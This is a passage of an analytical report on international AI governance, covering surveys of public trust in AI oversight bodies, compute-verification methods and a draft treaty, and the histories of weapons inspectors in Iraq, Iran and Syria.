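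Leaders' influence alone can't easily explain the Chinese answers. China's government promotes its own plan for global AI governance and defends the UN's role, yet Chinese respondents preferred national rules, especially for warfare. They may have been following the government's frequent talk of sovereignty instead, or giving the answer that felt safest. Lundgren and Tallberg think the publics of the two leading AI powers are less willing to share control because their countries have more to lose. National interest would then shape opinion without any cue from leaders. This is plausible but remains a guess, since the sample includes only two such countries.

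Within countries, people who favour cooperation even at the cost of sovereignty preferred international rules, while people who don't had almost no preference. This was the clearest divide, but it explains little because favouring such cooperation is nearly the same as preferring international rules. Confidence in the UN made only a modest difference, and left–right ideology made none. If people took their opinions from their party, we would expect a larger divide between left and right, at least in the United States. But Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology through views on income, ownership and welfare, pooled all seven countries, and did not report whether American Republicans and Democrats differed on international rules.

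### Whom Americans would trust with powerful AI

In March and April 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, asked 2,000 US adults how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 10, 78% answered 6 or higher and 48% answered 10 (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). The question gave the US government and a non-profit organisation as examples of such an entity and mentioned no international body.

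The next question was "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who named somebody, more than half chose a multinational or public-private partnership. Sargent and colleagues conclude that Americans trust international and multi-party bodies as overseers.

That conclusion goes further than the answers support. A public-private partnership can be entirely American, so adding the two together overstates support for an international arrangement. The question was also about who should run AI systems, which an inspectorate would never do. Someone could want American companies to run the systems and foreign inspectors to check them, or could welcome a joint laboratory but resent the inspectors.

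Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion. Some of these answers surely do mean that, because the survey offered no "don't know" option. But a person who distrusts the government, the companies and foreigners alike would have given the same answer. In support of the no-opinion interpretation, people who cared more about US leadership in AI were more likely to choose each of the listed options over "none of the above", as one would expect if that answer attracted people who had thought less about the matter.

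The survey also shows how national rivalry conflicts with the wish for oversight. According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. Sargent and colleagues estimated how each attitude changed the odds of choosing an option instead of "none of the above". Each extra point on the scale multiplies the odds by e^β, where β is the attitude's coefficient.

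Each additional point in the importance respondents gave to monitoring raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23% (β = 0.208) and the odds of choosing the US government by about 12% (β = 0.111). Each additional point of concern about China raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14% and had no clear effect on the multinational option. Americans who worry about AI itself therefore lean towards an international partnership, while those who worry about China lean towards the US government, and many people worry about both.

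A poll that made Americans choose between international coordination and US control would show which worry matters more to them. The closest is Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, in which Americans split almost evenly between national and international rules. But the question did not mention China or the race for leadership, which a politician arguing against an inspectorate would bring up.

### What choices between invented rules can predict

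Answers about imaginary options, called stated preferences, are good at showing which features attract people and in what order, because opinions of real organisations don't affect the answers. They are much worse at predicting how many people would support a particular body. In the Lundgren and Tallberg survey, "international" meant rules agreed by many countries. Respondents heard nothing about inspectors, access to laboratories, who would pay or what would happen to a country that refused. Someone who likes the idea of common rules may feel differently about a Chinese inspector in a Californian data centre, or an American one in Hangzhou.

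The invented proposals also had no sponsors or opponents, which on the sceptical view is the main omission. A real body would have a list of founding states, and a president or prime minister would call it a safeguard or a threat. The surveys therefore measure opinion before national politics has influenced it.

Dellmuth and colleagues think experiments like theirs probably understate real effects, because respondents see a statement once, while people outside a survey may hear it for years. They may be right about messages that nobody answers. In public debate, though, supporters and opponents speak at the same time, and people who hear both sides of an argument about an international court end up with more moderate views than people who hear only one. In the 2015 experiment on leaders' messages, people gave their ratings immediately after reading, so the effect might have faded by the following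 week. Koru and Mutz found that opinions were stable over several years, which makes such fading more likely.

Public opinion would affect a verification body mostly through its member governments. Sommerer and Tallberg found in an experiment that national politicians do consider public opinion when deciding on an organisation's authority and funding. This complicates the sceptical view, because leaders and the public would end up agreeing whether leaders follow public opinion or shape it. Distinguishing the two requires knowing whose views changed first.

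### How the American rejection could test the theory

The US government's open rejection of a global regulator at the Security Council in September 2026 offers a chance to test whether leaders influence public opinion on AI oversight. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey provides a baseline from nine months earlier, when Americans had no clear preference, so the government was not defying strong public demand for international rules. The leaders of Germany and South Africa signed the call for a new institution that same week. If leaders do influence opinion, repeating the survey with the same questions should show a growing preference for international rules in those two countries compared with the United States. If people instead judge the body itself, there should be no such difference, because the body does not exist yet.

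The comparison has weaknesses. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 may have made people everywhere more willing to accept oversight, so only the differences between countries would be informative. The December baseline may also already reflect some of the US government's influence, because the government made global dominance in AI its official aim in July 2025. Most Americans have probably never heard what the US representative told the Security Council, so unchanged opinions could mean either that leaders have little influence or that the message didn't reach people. The survey would therefore have to ask what people had heard.

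An experiment would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could randomly split Americans into four groups, telling one that the White House had rejected an international AI body, another that more than 20 countries had called for one, a third both things and a fourth nothing. They would need to compare Republicans with Democrats, because if rejection by a Republican administration turned Republicans against the body and Democrats toward it, overall support might not change. They should also ask again a few weeks later.

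The most useful version of the survey would vary the description of the inspecting body as well as the message about it. Half the respondents would read about an inspectorate that treats every country alike and publishes how it makes decisions, and half about a secretive one that a few powerful states control. If a White House rejection left people equally opposed to both, national politics would decide public support. If the fair inspectorate kept more of its support, especially among people who back the president, its design would matter even where the government is hostile.

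## The view that verification should not depend on trust

Public support for a verification body would not make the American and Chinese governments believe each other. Arms-control specialists have long assumed that rival governments accept only evidence they can check themselves. If so, the body's standing matters little, because it can schedule visits and keep records without any government having to rely on its judgment.

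The United States and the Soviet Union verified their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles this way. The treaty allowed each side to watch the gates of a former missile factory on the other's territory for thirteen years. Inspectors could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile. They worked for their own governments, and no international agency was involved.

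Such an arrangement would meet half of the American objection to a global regulator. The United States would not have to accept an outsider's verdict on a Chinese laboratory, but it would have to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Both governments would also have to want a deal already. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on arms control and AI, points out that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A government that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to join a system that warns its rival.

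### Accounting for computing power

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so most proposals check what the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate ways of checking, three that rely on equipment and three that rely on people, so that one can catch what another misses.

The equipment helps inspectors check how a data centre's chips were used. The operator declares every job the chips ran. Inspectors confirm as many declarations as they can, then work out whether the unconfirmed time would be enough for a banned training run. Suppose a site has 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and runs of more than 10²⁴ operations are banned, which is the limit in a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. By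 their figures, 16 H100s would need about two years for a run of that size, or roughly 280,000 chip-hours. The site has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so inspectors can rule out a banned run in that month by confirming just over 96% of them. A run spread over a year would need only 0.3% of the site's time, so inspectors would have to confirm 99.7%.

To confirm a declaration, inspectors can repeat a randomly chosen part of the job and see whether the result matches. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks catch at least one is

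1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are. The year-long cheat would have to falsify about three in a thousand and would almost certainly be caught. Repeating the job is harder than the statistics. The computers that do it would hold the developer's secrets, so both sides have to trust them, and AI computations don't always give exactly the same result twice.

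A chip could also produce its own evidence. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which uses it to sign a record of what it ran. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the record came from that chip and is unaltered. The H100 can already sign reports about its own state, but Nvidia designed the feature to reassure customers who rent chips in the cloud. A government that owns the chip can open it in a laboratory and try to extract the key.

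Cankaya and colleagues would instead collect the evidence outside the chip. Their proposed device sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and computes a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short string of digits that changes if the data change and cannot feasibly be used to recover the data. The inspectors store the hashes and can later demand the data behind any of them, which a separate facility then checks. A passive splitter in the optical fibre sends the operator a copy of the light, so the operator sees every hash that leaves. The device would not stop a secret training run, but it should stop the operator from sending the result out through the cables unnoticed.

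A cruder method is to limit the cables between chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest connecting chips in small groups, with a link to the rest that is fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow for efficient training. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the developer's code.

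### Inspectors, insiders and satellites

At sites they know about, inspectors can begin with simple work, such as counting chips and installing cameras to make sure the chips stay in place. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for immature technology. A government that cannot trust a signed message from a chip can send someone to check the chip in person.

Insiders can report activity that cameras miss. A secret project needs skilled people, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies together employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Neither interviews nor whistleblower programmes need new technology. Baker and colleagues caution that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A small team working on a new algorithm with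 ordinary computers might have nobody willing to talk.

Each state's intelligence services would search for undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how small a data centre must be to escape notice. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In a test sample, a program that searched satellite images found every site above that size and missed every one below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. These figures come from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

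They also assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a determined state might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest and leave around a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues say that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that pace, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years, too few for the satellites to find.

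In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. Physical inspection is the only verification method on the list that is ready now. The table shows what is available and what is missing for each method.

| Method | Available now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that sign records of their work | Signed reports, built for cloud customers | Protection against a state that owns the chip: 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |
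| Monitors on cables | Most of the parts | A working device and a facility for checking the data |
| Repeating declared jobs | The basic technique | Computers that both sides trust |
| Site inspections | Yes | Enough staff for a constant presence |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes | Protection across borders, and evidence of how well they work |
| Satellites and other intelligence | Good for large sites | A way to find small or hidden ones |

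### The draft treaty on superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full treaty text designed for governments that distrust each other. The institute is an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared and monitored site. These rules are much stricter than anything in the leaders' call of September 2026, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for them does not exist.

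An Executive Council would govern the agreement, at first with only the United States and China as members. Either could veto the decisions of a joint technical body, which would keep the register of chips, receive declarations and gather reports from inspectors, whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies. The technical body would give both countries everything it had, unfiltered, and each would reach its own conclusion with the help of its own intelligence agencies. For a training run that needs approval, American and Chinese inspectors would both be on site, and both would have to agree in writing before the run could start.

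The technical body would hardly need a reputation with its main users, the United States and China. If its register omitted a Chinese site that American satellites had photographed, the US government would notice. Scher and colleagues don't propose giving the body its own intelligence service, because the great powers already have strong reasons to watch each other.

The design is weakest at dealing with suspected secret sites. A member could ask for a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours, but the Council must approve it by consensus. By the draft's wording, the United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. Blocking it would look like an admission of guilt, and Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, but the other side would still not know what was in the building.

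### Who certifies the equipment

Equipment can replace trust in a verifier only if people trust the equipment. A chip may contain a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets its designer falsify the records, and a buyer can't find one by looking at the chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss this problem in *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees. They consider a "guarantee processor", a small chip that would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof case and certify what the AI chip does. They mention the long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

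They conclude that an international body would eventually have to settle the design, oversee the factories and keep a register. Rivals could design the processor together and make each other justify every choice. Or each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. A country outside both blocs could then trust the device as long as it trusted the blocs not to collude.

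In the factories, staff from each bloc would watch production and test about one device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 tampered devices into the batch, there would be a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the sample included at least one, and the testers would still have to recognise the flaw. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single technique adequate against a highly capable adversary.

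Their own design does not need a chip that both sides trust, because each side monitors the other's components with its own. It still needs someone to guard the building so that no data leave by another route, and someone to run the facility that checks the data behind the hashes. Both sides must therefore trust the people in charge of these two buildings instead of the chip. If those people worked for a joint body, verification would still depend partly on that body's standing.

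### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to investigate. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not scientific findings. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

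Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes how supporters and opponents of a test ban used the same uncertainty to argue their side. A state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but it was uncertain how easily. Opponents made the most generous assumptions about how easy this would be for a cheat, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught.

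People can disagree like this without any bad faith. Suppose a satellite image shows something twice as likely to appear if a rival is running a secret project as if it is not. The rule for updating a belief is

new odds = old odds × 2

An official who had put the chance of cheating at 10% should now put it at 18%, and one who had put it at 60% should now put it at 75%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same image, but they may still advise their government differently.

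An AI agreement would raise many such disputes. Negotiators would have to decide how large a secret run the system must catch, how quickly, and with what probability. Daley expects opponents to present each imaginable way of cheating as proof that no agreement can work. Joint testing before negotiations could narrow the argument, but it took scientists two decades to do this for the later nuclear test ban. Daley adds that a testing panel would not help if the parties distrusted it.

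The 1963 test ban treaty also supports checking without trust. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which were easier to detect from a distance, but not underground tests, which required visits. An AI agreement based on the same principle could probably cover very large data centres but would have to exclude small ones.

### What the evidence gives away

More visits would have left less doubt in 1963, but they would also have given each side more chances to spy. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose research Daley summarises, argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves a state is complying can also show its enemy where to attack.

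*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how cooperation suffers when a technology has both civilian and military uses. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, but a fermentation tank can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. Daley puts AI data centres somewhere in between. They are easy to recognise, but one building may serve a chatbot, a medical research project and an army. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a laboratory organises its most valuable work.

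Daley describes a vicious circle. Fear of spying makes a state restrict access, which leaves more doubt about whether it complies. The doubt helps opponents at home, who demand stricter checks, and these increase the fear of spying. AI may speed this up, because a rival can also use software that detects a secret run to draw conclusions from harmless-looking records, including ones it stored years earlier.

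Engineers can reduce how much information inspections leak. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the inspecting side receives only hashes, and the operator can see that it receives nothing else. Daley wants every monitoring channel to let the inspected party check what others collected and kept. But regular confirmations alone might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and nobody has shown that such filters would work against a hostile state.

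The draft treaty puts assurance ahead of secrecy. Inspectors on a challenge visit would report only what concerned the agreement, but the technical body could not withhold anything from the United States or China, including what it learned about a French developer's training run. At military and intelligence sites, the draft allows foreigners less physical access and uses more automatic monitoring. It would therefore rely most on the least developed methods at the sites where a secret project would be easiest to hide.

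### Who still has to trust somebody

For the United States and China, these methods could remove most of the need for trust at large, declared data centres, and could do so fairly soon with inspectors in the buildings. Elsewhere, both countries would depend on intelligence, which can find a large project but can't prove that no small one exists. Koopmanschap and Barten, who are fairly optimistic about tracking known chips, did not examine how either country would check the other's domestic enforcement.

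Whistleblowers need more trust than the governments do, because an engineer who reports a secret training run has to rely on strangers to hide her name and protect her family. The draft treaty would cancel secrecy clauses in employment contracts and require members to offer asylum. But it would also allow a researcher's own government to oversee interviews, ostensibly to prevent misconduct, and few people would reveal a state secret in front of an official of that state.

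Most governments could not check the findings themselves. Moldova, which signed the leaders' call, can buy satellite pictures but is unlikely to have sources inside a Chinese or American laboratory. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find intelligence harder to verify than other evidence, since an agency that showed its proof might expose its source. If the United States and China each said the other was complying, their agreement could reassure Moldova somewhat, since they are rivals, unless both had an interest in keeping quiet. If they accused each other, Moldova would have to pick a side or ask the technical body. Under the draft treaty, countries outside the Council would see sensitive information only if the Council chose to share it. The technical body would therefore most need credibility with these countries, because they could see the least of its work.

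Citizens, including American and Chinese ones, are in an even worse position. They would depend on their own government to tell them whether the rival had complied, and that government might want a reason to leave the agreement or to stay in it. Anyone who doubted their government's account could turn only to an outside body, and would then have to decide whether to believe its inspectors.

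## Whether inspectors stay believed: Iraq, Iran, Syria and Fukushima

In December 2002, while UN inspectors were searching Iraq for banned weapons and the Bush administration was preparing for war, Gallup asked Americans whom they would believe if the administration said it had evidence of such weapons and the inspectors said they had found none. Moore reported in *Public Taking Wait-and-See Attitude on U.N. Inspections* that 52% would have believed the administration and 36% the inspectors. American troops invaded three months later, and the search that followed found no stockpiles.

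Inspectors meet far fewer people than peacekeepers do. They read records, count equipment, take samples and argue with officials, usually on closed sites, so hardly anyone can judge them by how they behave. Most people know only who sent them and what they concluded. Their record is therefore useful for asking whether people see a body as impartial because of its staff, its behaviour or a verdict they like.

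### UNSCOM's borrowed inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled Iraq's nuclear program. Iraq had lost the war and had to accept inspectors who could go anywhere at any time.

UNSCOM had no regular budget, so governments lent it inspectors and went on paying them. Its spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, said in a Yale-UN Oral History (2001) that UNSCOM asked the British Foreign Office for somebody, and the Foreign Office offered him the job and paid his salary. The French gave protective suits, the Germans helicopters and the Americans laboratory equipment. UNSCOM could start work within weeks, often with a country's best experts, but the experts' careers depended on the governments that had sent them.

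The inspectors supervised the destruction of Iraq's declared chemical weapons and found enough evidence to make Iraq admit to a biological programme. But Iraq had secretly destroyed part of its arsenal. Buchanan recalled Iraqis pointing to a heap of mangled metal and saying it was 25 warheads. The inspectors spent years weighing fragments and looking for serial numbers, and often could not confirm such claims.

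From 1995 UN inspectors increasingly expected Iraq to prove that it had no prohibited items left. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by the body that replaced UNSCOM, concedes that this can be impossible. Iraq complained that the inspectors would always want more and that their real purpose was to prolong economic sanctions. As often happens, the inspectors had a mandate they lacked the means to fulfil, but here this made the inspected side lose faith as well.

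Iraq also said that the inspectors were spies, and some of them were. Gellman (1999) reported in the *Washington Post* that American intelligence had hidden equipment inside UNSCOM's camera network. The network covered more than 300 Iraqi sites and, from 1996, sent its pictures to Baghdad by radio. Intelligence operatives posing as ordinary technicians built the relay stations with antennas inside that picked up the Iraqi army's everyday communications. The United States told neither Rolf Ekeus, the Swede who first led UNSCOM, nor his Australian successor, Richard Butler. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA did tell their American deputy, Charles Duelfer.

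Gellman's sources were anonymous, and Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relays apart. But the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to deny it.

UNSCOM's leaders had agreed to a separate operation in which inspectors eavesdropped on the Iraqi units that moved and hid weapons. Time reported that Israeli intelligence supplied the scanners. The United States gave UNSCOM the intercepts that concerned disarmament and kept the rest, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. The UN had asked governments to help with intelligence, so this was arguably within the mandate, but an Iraqi officer would probably not have distinguished it from ordinary spying.

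American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting arms control and thought discovery unlikely. One said they did not want to rely on a multinational body that might stop operating. This is a problem for the view that verification should not depend on trust. A government that believes only information it collects itself has a reason to use the joint body as cover for collecting it, and then nobody else can rely on that body.

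The spying reports came when UNSCOM was already in trouble. It had left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country, and Iraq refused to let it back. In *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999), diplomats said the inspection system was now less likely to survive, and Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Butler later accused Russia, China and France of lying about some nerve agent samples to kill the commission, though he had his own reputation to defend. Even if he was right, UNSCOM's opponents no longer needed to invent a charge, because the spying charge was true.

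### UNMOVIC's employees

A UN panel led by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, as Springer reported in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. It also wanted inspections to be, if anything, more intrusive. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, which may explain why it blamed the staffing rather than the inspections.

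In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). France, Russia and China abstained, according to the Washington Institute. The new chairman, Hans Blix, a Swede who had led the IAEA, wanted staff to have complete allegiance to the UN and wanted to stop "borrowing" experts, according to the Arms Control Association's *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food*. The table shows the main changes.

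| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Who employed the inspectors | Governments, which lent and paid them | The UN, on fixed-term or short contracts |
| Money | Donations and frozen Iraqi assets, then a share of Iraq's oil revenue from 1996 | A share of Iraq's oil revenue |
| Equipment | Mostly on loan from governments | Mostly its own |
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors, none for the others | Several weeks for everyone |
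| Inspection and analysis | The same people did both | Separate divisions |

UNMOVIC built a list of trained inspectors from more than 50 countries, and governments lost their say over who joined. The British government told Parliament in 2002 that it knew of seven Britons working full-time for UNMOVIC, and that UNMOVIC did not have to tell the government whom it hired (Hansard 2002). But few countries have people who once made biological weapons, and UNMOVIC struggled to find every kind of expert it needed. It kept about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff.

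Iraq seems to have objected to more than who employed the inspectors, because it kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years. It gave way only in late 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. According to UNMOVIC's review, the mix of nationalities made it impossible for Iraq to accuse every team of a hidden agenda, but in January 2003 Saddam Hussein accused the inspectors of intelligence work. Iraq still let them into the sites they asked to see, which UNSCOM had rarely managed for long. The threat of war probably explains this access better than the inspectors' new contracts do, and Iraq also had much less left to hide.

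UNMOVIC found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and had Iraq start destroying them, but it found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The IAEA told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi uranium purchase in Niger were fakes. Vice President Dick Cheney said that the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, was wrong. UNMOVIC and the IAEA lost the American government's trust because they did not find what it was sure existed. UNSCOM had earlier lost the trust of Iraq and Russia, partly because it was too close to the United States.

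Americans could approve of the inspectors' work and still not rely on their findings. In January 2003, 76% said that the inspectors were doing a good job and 17% a poor one, according to Carlson in *Inspecting the Inspectors*. CBS News found that month that 77% wanted them to keep looking if they had no "smoking gun". But in Gallup's poll the previous December, 73% of those who believed that Iraq had banned weapons or programmes, or were unsure, thought it had hidden them too well for the inspectors to find. Good work by the inspectors could not settle the matter, because they would find nothing whether Iraq had nothing to find or had hidden it too well.

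Loyalty to the president also played a part. Nearly equal shares trusted the administration (66%) and the UN (65%) at least moderately on Iraq, but 32% trusted the administration a great deal, compared with only 13% for the UN. By late January, Gallup found Americans divided over which they trusted more. Opinion had evidently shifted, although the two questions were not identical.

### How the IAEA reaches a conclusion

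The IAEA avoids some of UNSCOM's problems because it has a permanent staff and checks nuclear material under agreements that states have signed. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the three kinds of information the agency combines. States declare what they have. Inspectors collect their own data, for example by measuring material or taking samples. The agency also uses open sources, such as trade news and scientific articles, and information that governments volunteer about each other. Analysts compare the three and reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year.

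Much of this is bookkeeping. For each site and period, the agency works out

missing material = opening stock + material added − material removed − closing stock

A hypothetical plant that starts with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 20 and ships 15 should hold 105. If inspectors measure 104, one kilogram is unaccounted for, and they have to judge whether measurement error could explain the difference. The result means little unless someone has physically checked the closing stock.

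Governments, rather than inspectors and analysts, decide how to respond to findings. The director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports to a board of 35 governments, which votes on whether a state has broken its obligations and can refer it to the Security Council. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the agency's accountability as strong because it rests on physical measurement. It rates the agency's legitimacy as weaker because governments enforce the rules unevenly and great-power politics takes over once the findings leave the agency.

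### Iran's quarrel with the IAEA

Iran's complaints about the agency began long before the strikes of 2025. The board first referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006 over undeclared activities, and UN sanctions followed. In 2018 Israel announced it had stolen Iran's nuclear archive, and some of the agency's later questions about old, undeclared sites drew on material from the archive. Iran said the agency was relying on forgeries from an enemy. In 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors in retaliation for criticism by the United States and European governments at a board meeting.

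On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations for failing since 2019 to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. Nineteen governments voted for the resolution, three voted against it and eleven abstained. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. During the war the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told reporters that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Iran's foreign ministry answered that he had said so too late, and said that a biased report had given the attackers a pretext.

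The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety at the end of June. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, as Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reported. Grossi had told the board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear sites violate international law, but Iran wanted him to name the countries that had broken it. The agency has a mandate to inspect Iran's nuclear material but none to judge other countries' air strikes. Iran could still argue that the agency was enforcing its rules against Iran while staying neutral about Israel and the United States.

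In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. Two months later Britain, France, Germany and the United States prepared another resolution. The governments at that meeting did not really disagree about the agency's latest report:

- Britain, France and Germany praised its impartiality and objectivity (E3's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025)).
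- Russia (2025) found nothing in it that called for a resolution.
- Iran's ambassador cited it as evidence that the attacks had caused the problem (Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*).

The board passed the resolution on 20 November, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day, according to the chronology in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), Tabnak's Persian version of an agency report. The agency's staff and methods had not changed since September. The immediate cause of the cancellation was a vote by governments, although the return of UN sanctions that autumn had already damaged relations.

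On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* notes that a day earlier the agency had reported renewed activity near the previously bombed sites. This was the second time an attack came a day after the agency or its board had published something unfavourable to Iran. Such operations take more than a day to plan, so the timing does not show that the agency caused either war. But Iranian officials can now easily claim that cooperating with inspectors leads to being bombed.

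The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Iran, Russia and China said the decision had no legal basis and politicised a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's mission had already demanded an end to what it called the agency's "unprofessional, unobjective" and politically influenced reporting, according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The EU (2026) again praised the agency as impartial. Russia and China can veto any new Security Council sanctions.

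In its report of 13 November 2026 the agency said that it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. It was reporting a gap in its knowledge, not accusing Iran of diversion. Before the June 2025 strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains some 264 kilograms of the fissile isotope uranium-235. The agency assumes that a bomb takes about 25 kilograms of that isotope, so with further enrichment the stock could supply around ten bombs. Since the strikes the agency has had no figure for the current stock, and it cannot tell whether the uranium is under rubble or somewhere else. It suggested that Iran take small, gradual steps towards letting inspectors return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

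Two days later Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*). On 19 November the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling". Grossi told the board that in the last quarter his inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant, which the strikes had not damaged (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The Iranian ambassador replied that blaming Iran meant blaming the victim, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV (2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*).

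No published poll seems to track what Iranians have thought of the agency since the strikes, and many would hesitate to praise it to a pollster. The documented hostility comes from the government. Although the government accuses the agency of bias, it does not seem to rule out working with the same inspectors on better terms. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a wider agreement.

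### Syria and the power to name the culprit

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the treaty that bans these weapons. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared a stockpile for destruction. After reports of further attacks, the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission in 2014 that could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them.

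From 2015, a joint panel of the OPCW and the UN was responsible for identifying who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the panel's renewal in November 2017. Britain then proposed giving the OPCW itself the power to assign blame. The OPCW's member states agreed in June 2018 by 82 votes to 24, and the organisation created a new team to identify perpetrators in Syria. Russia, Iran and Syria voted against, saying the decision went beyond the treaty and took over the role of the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

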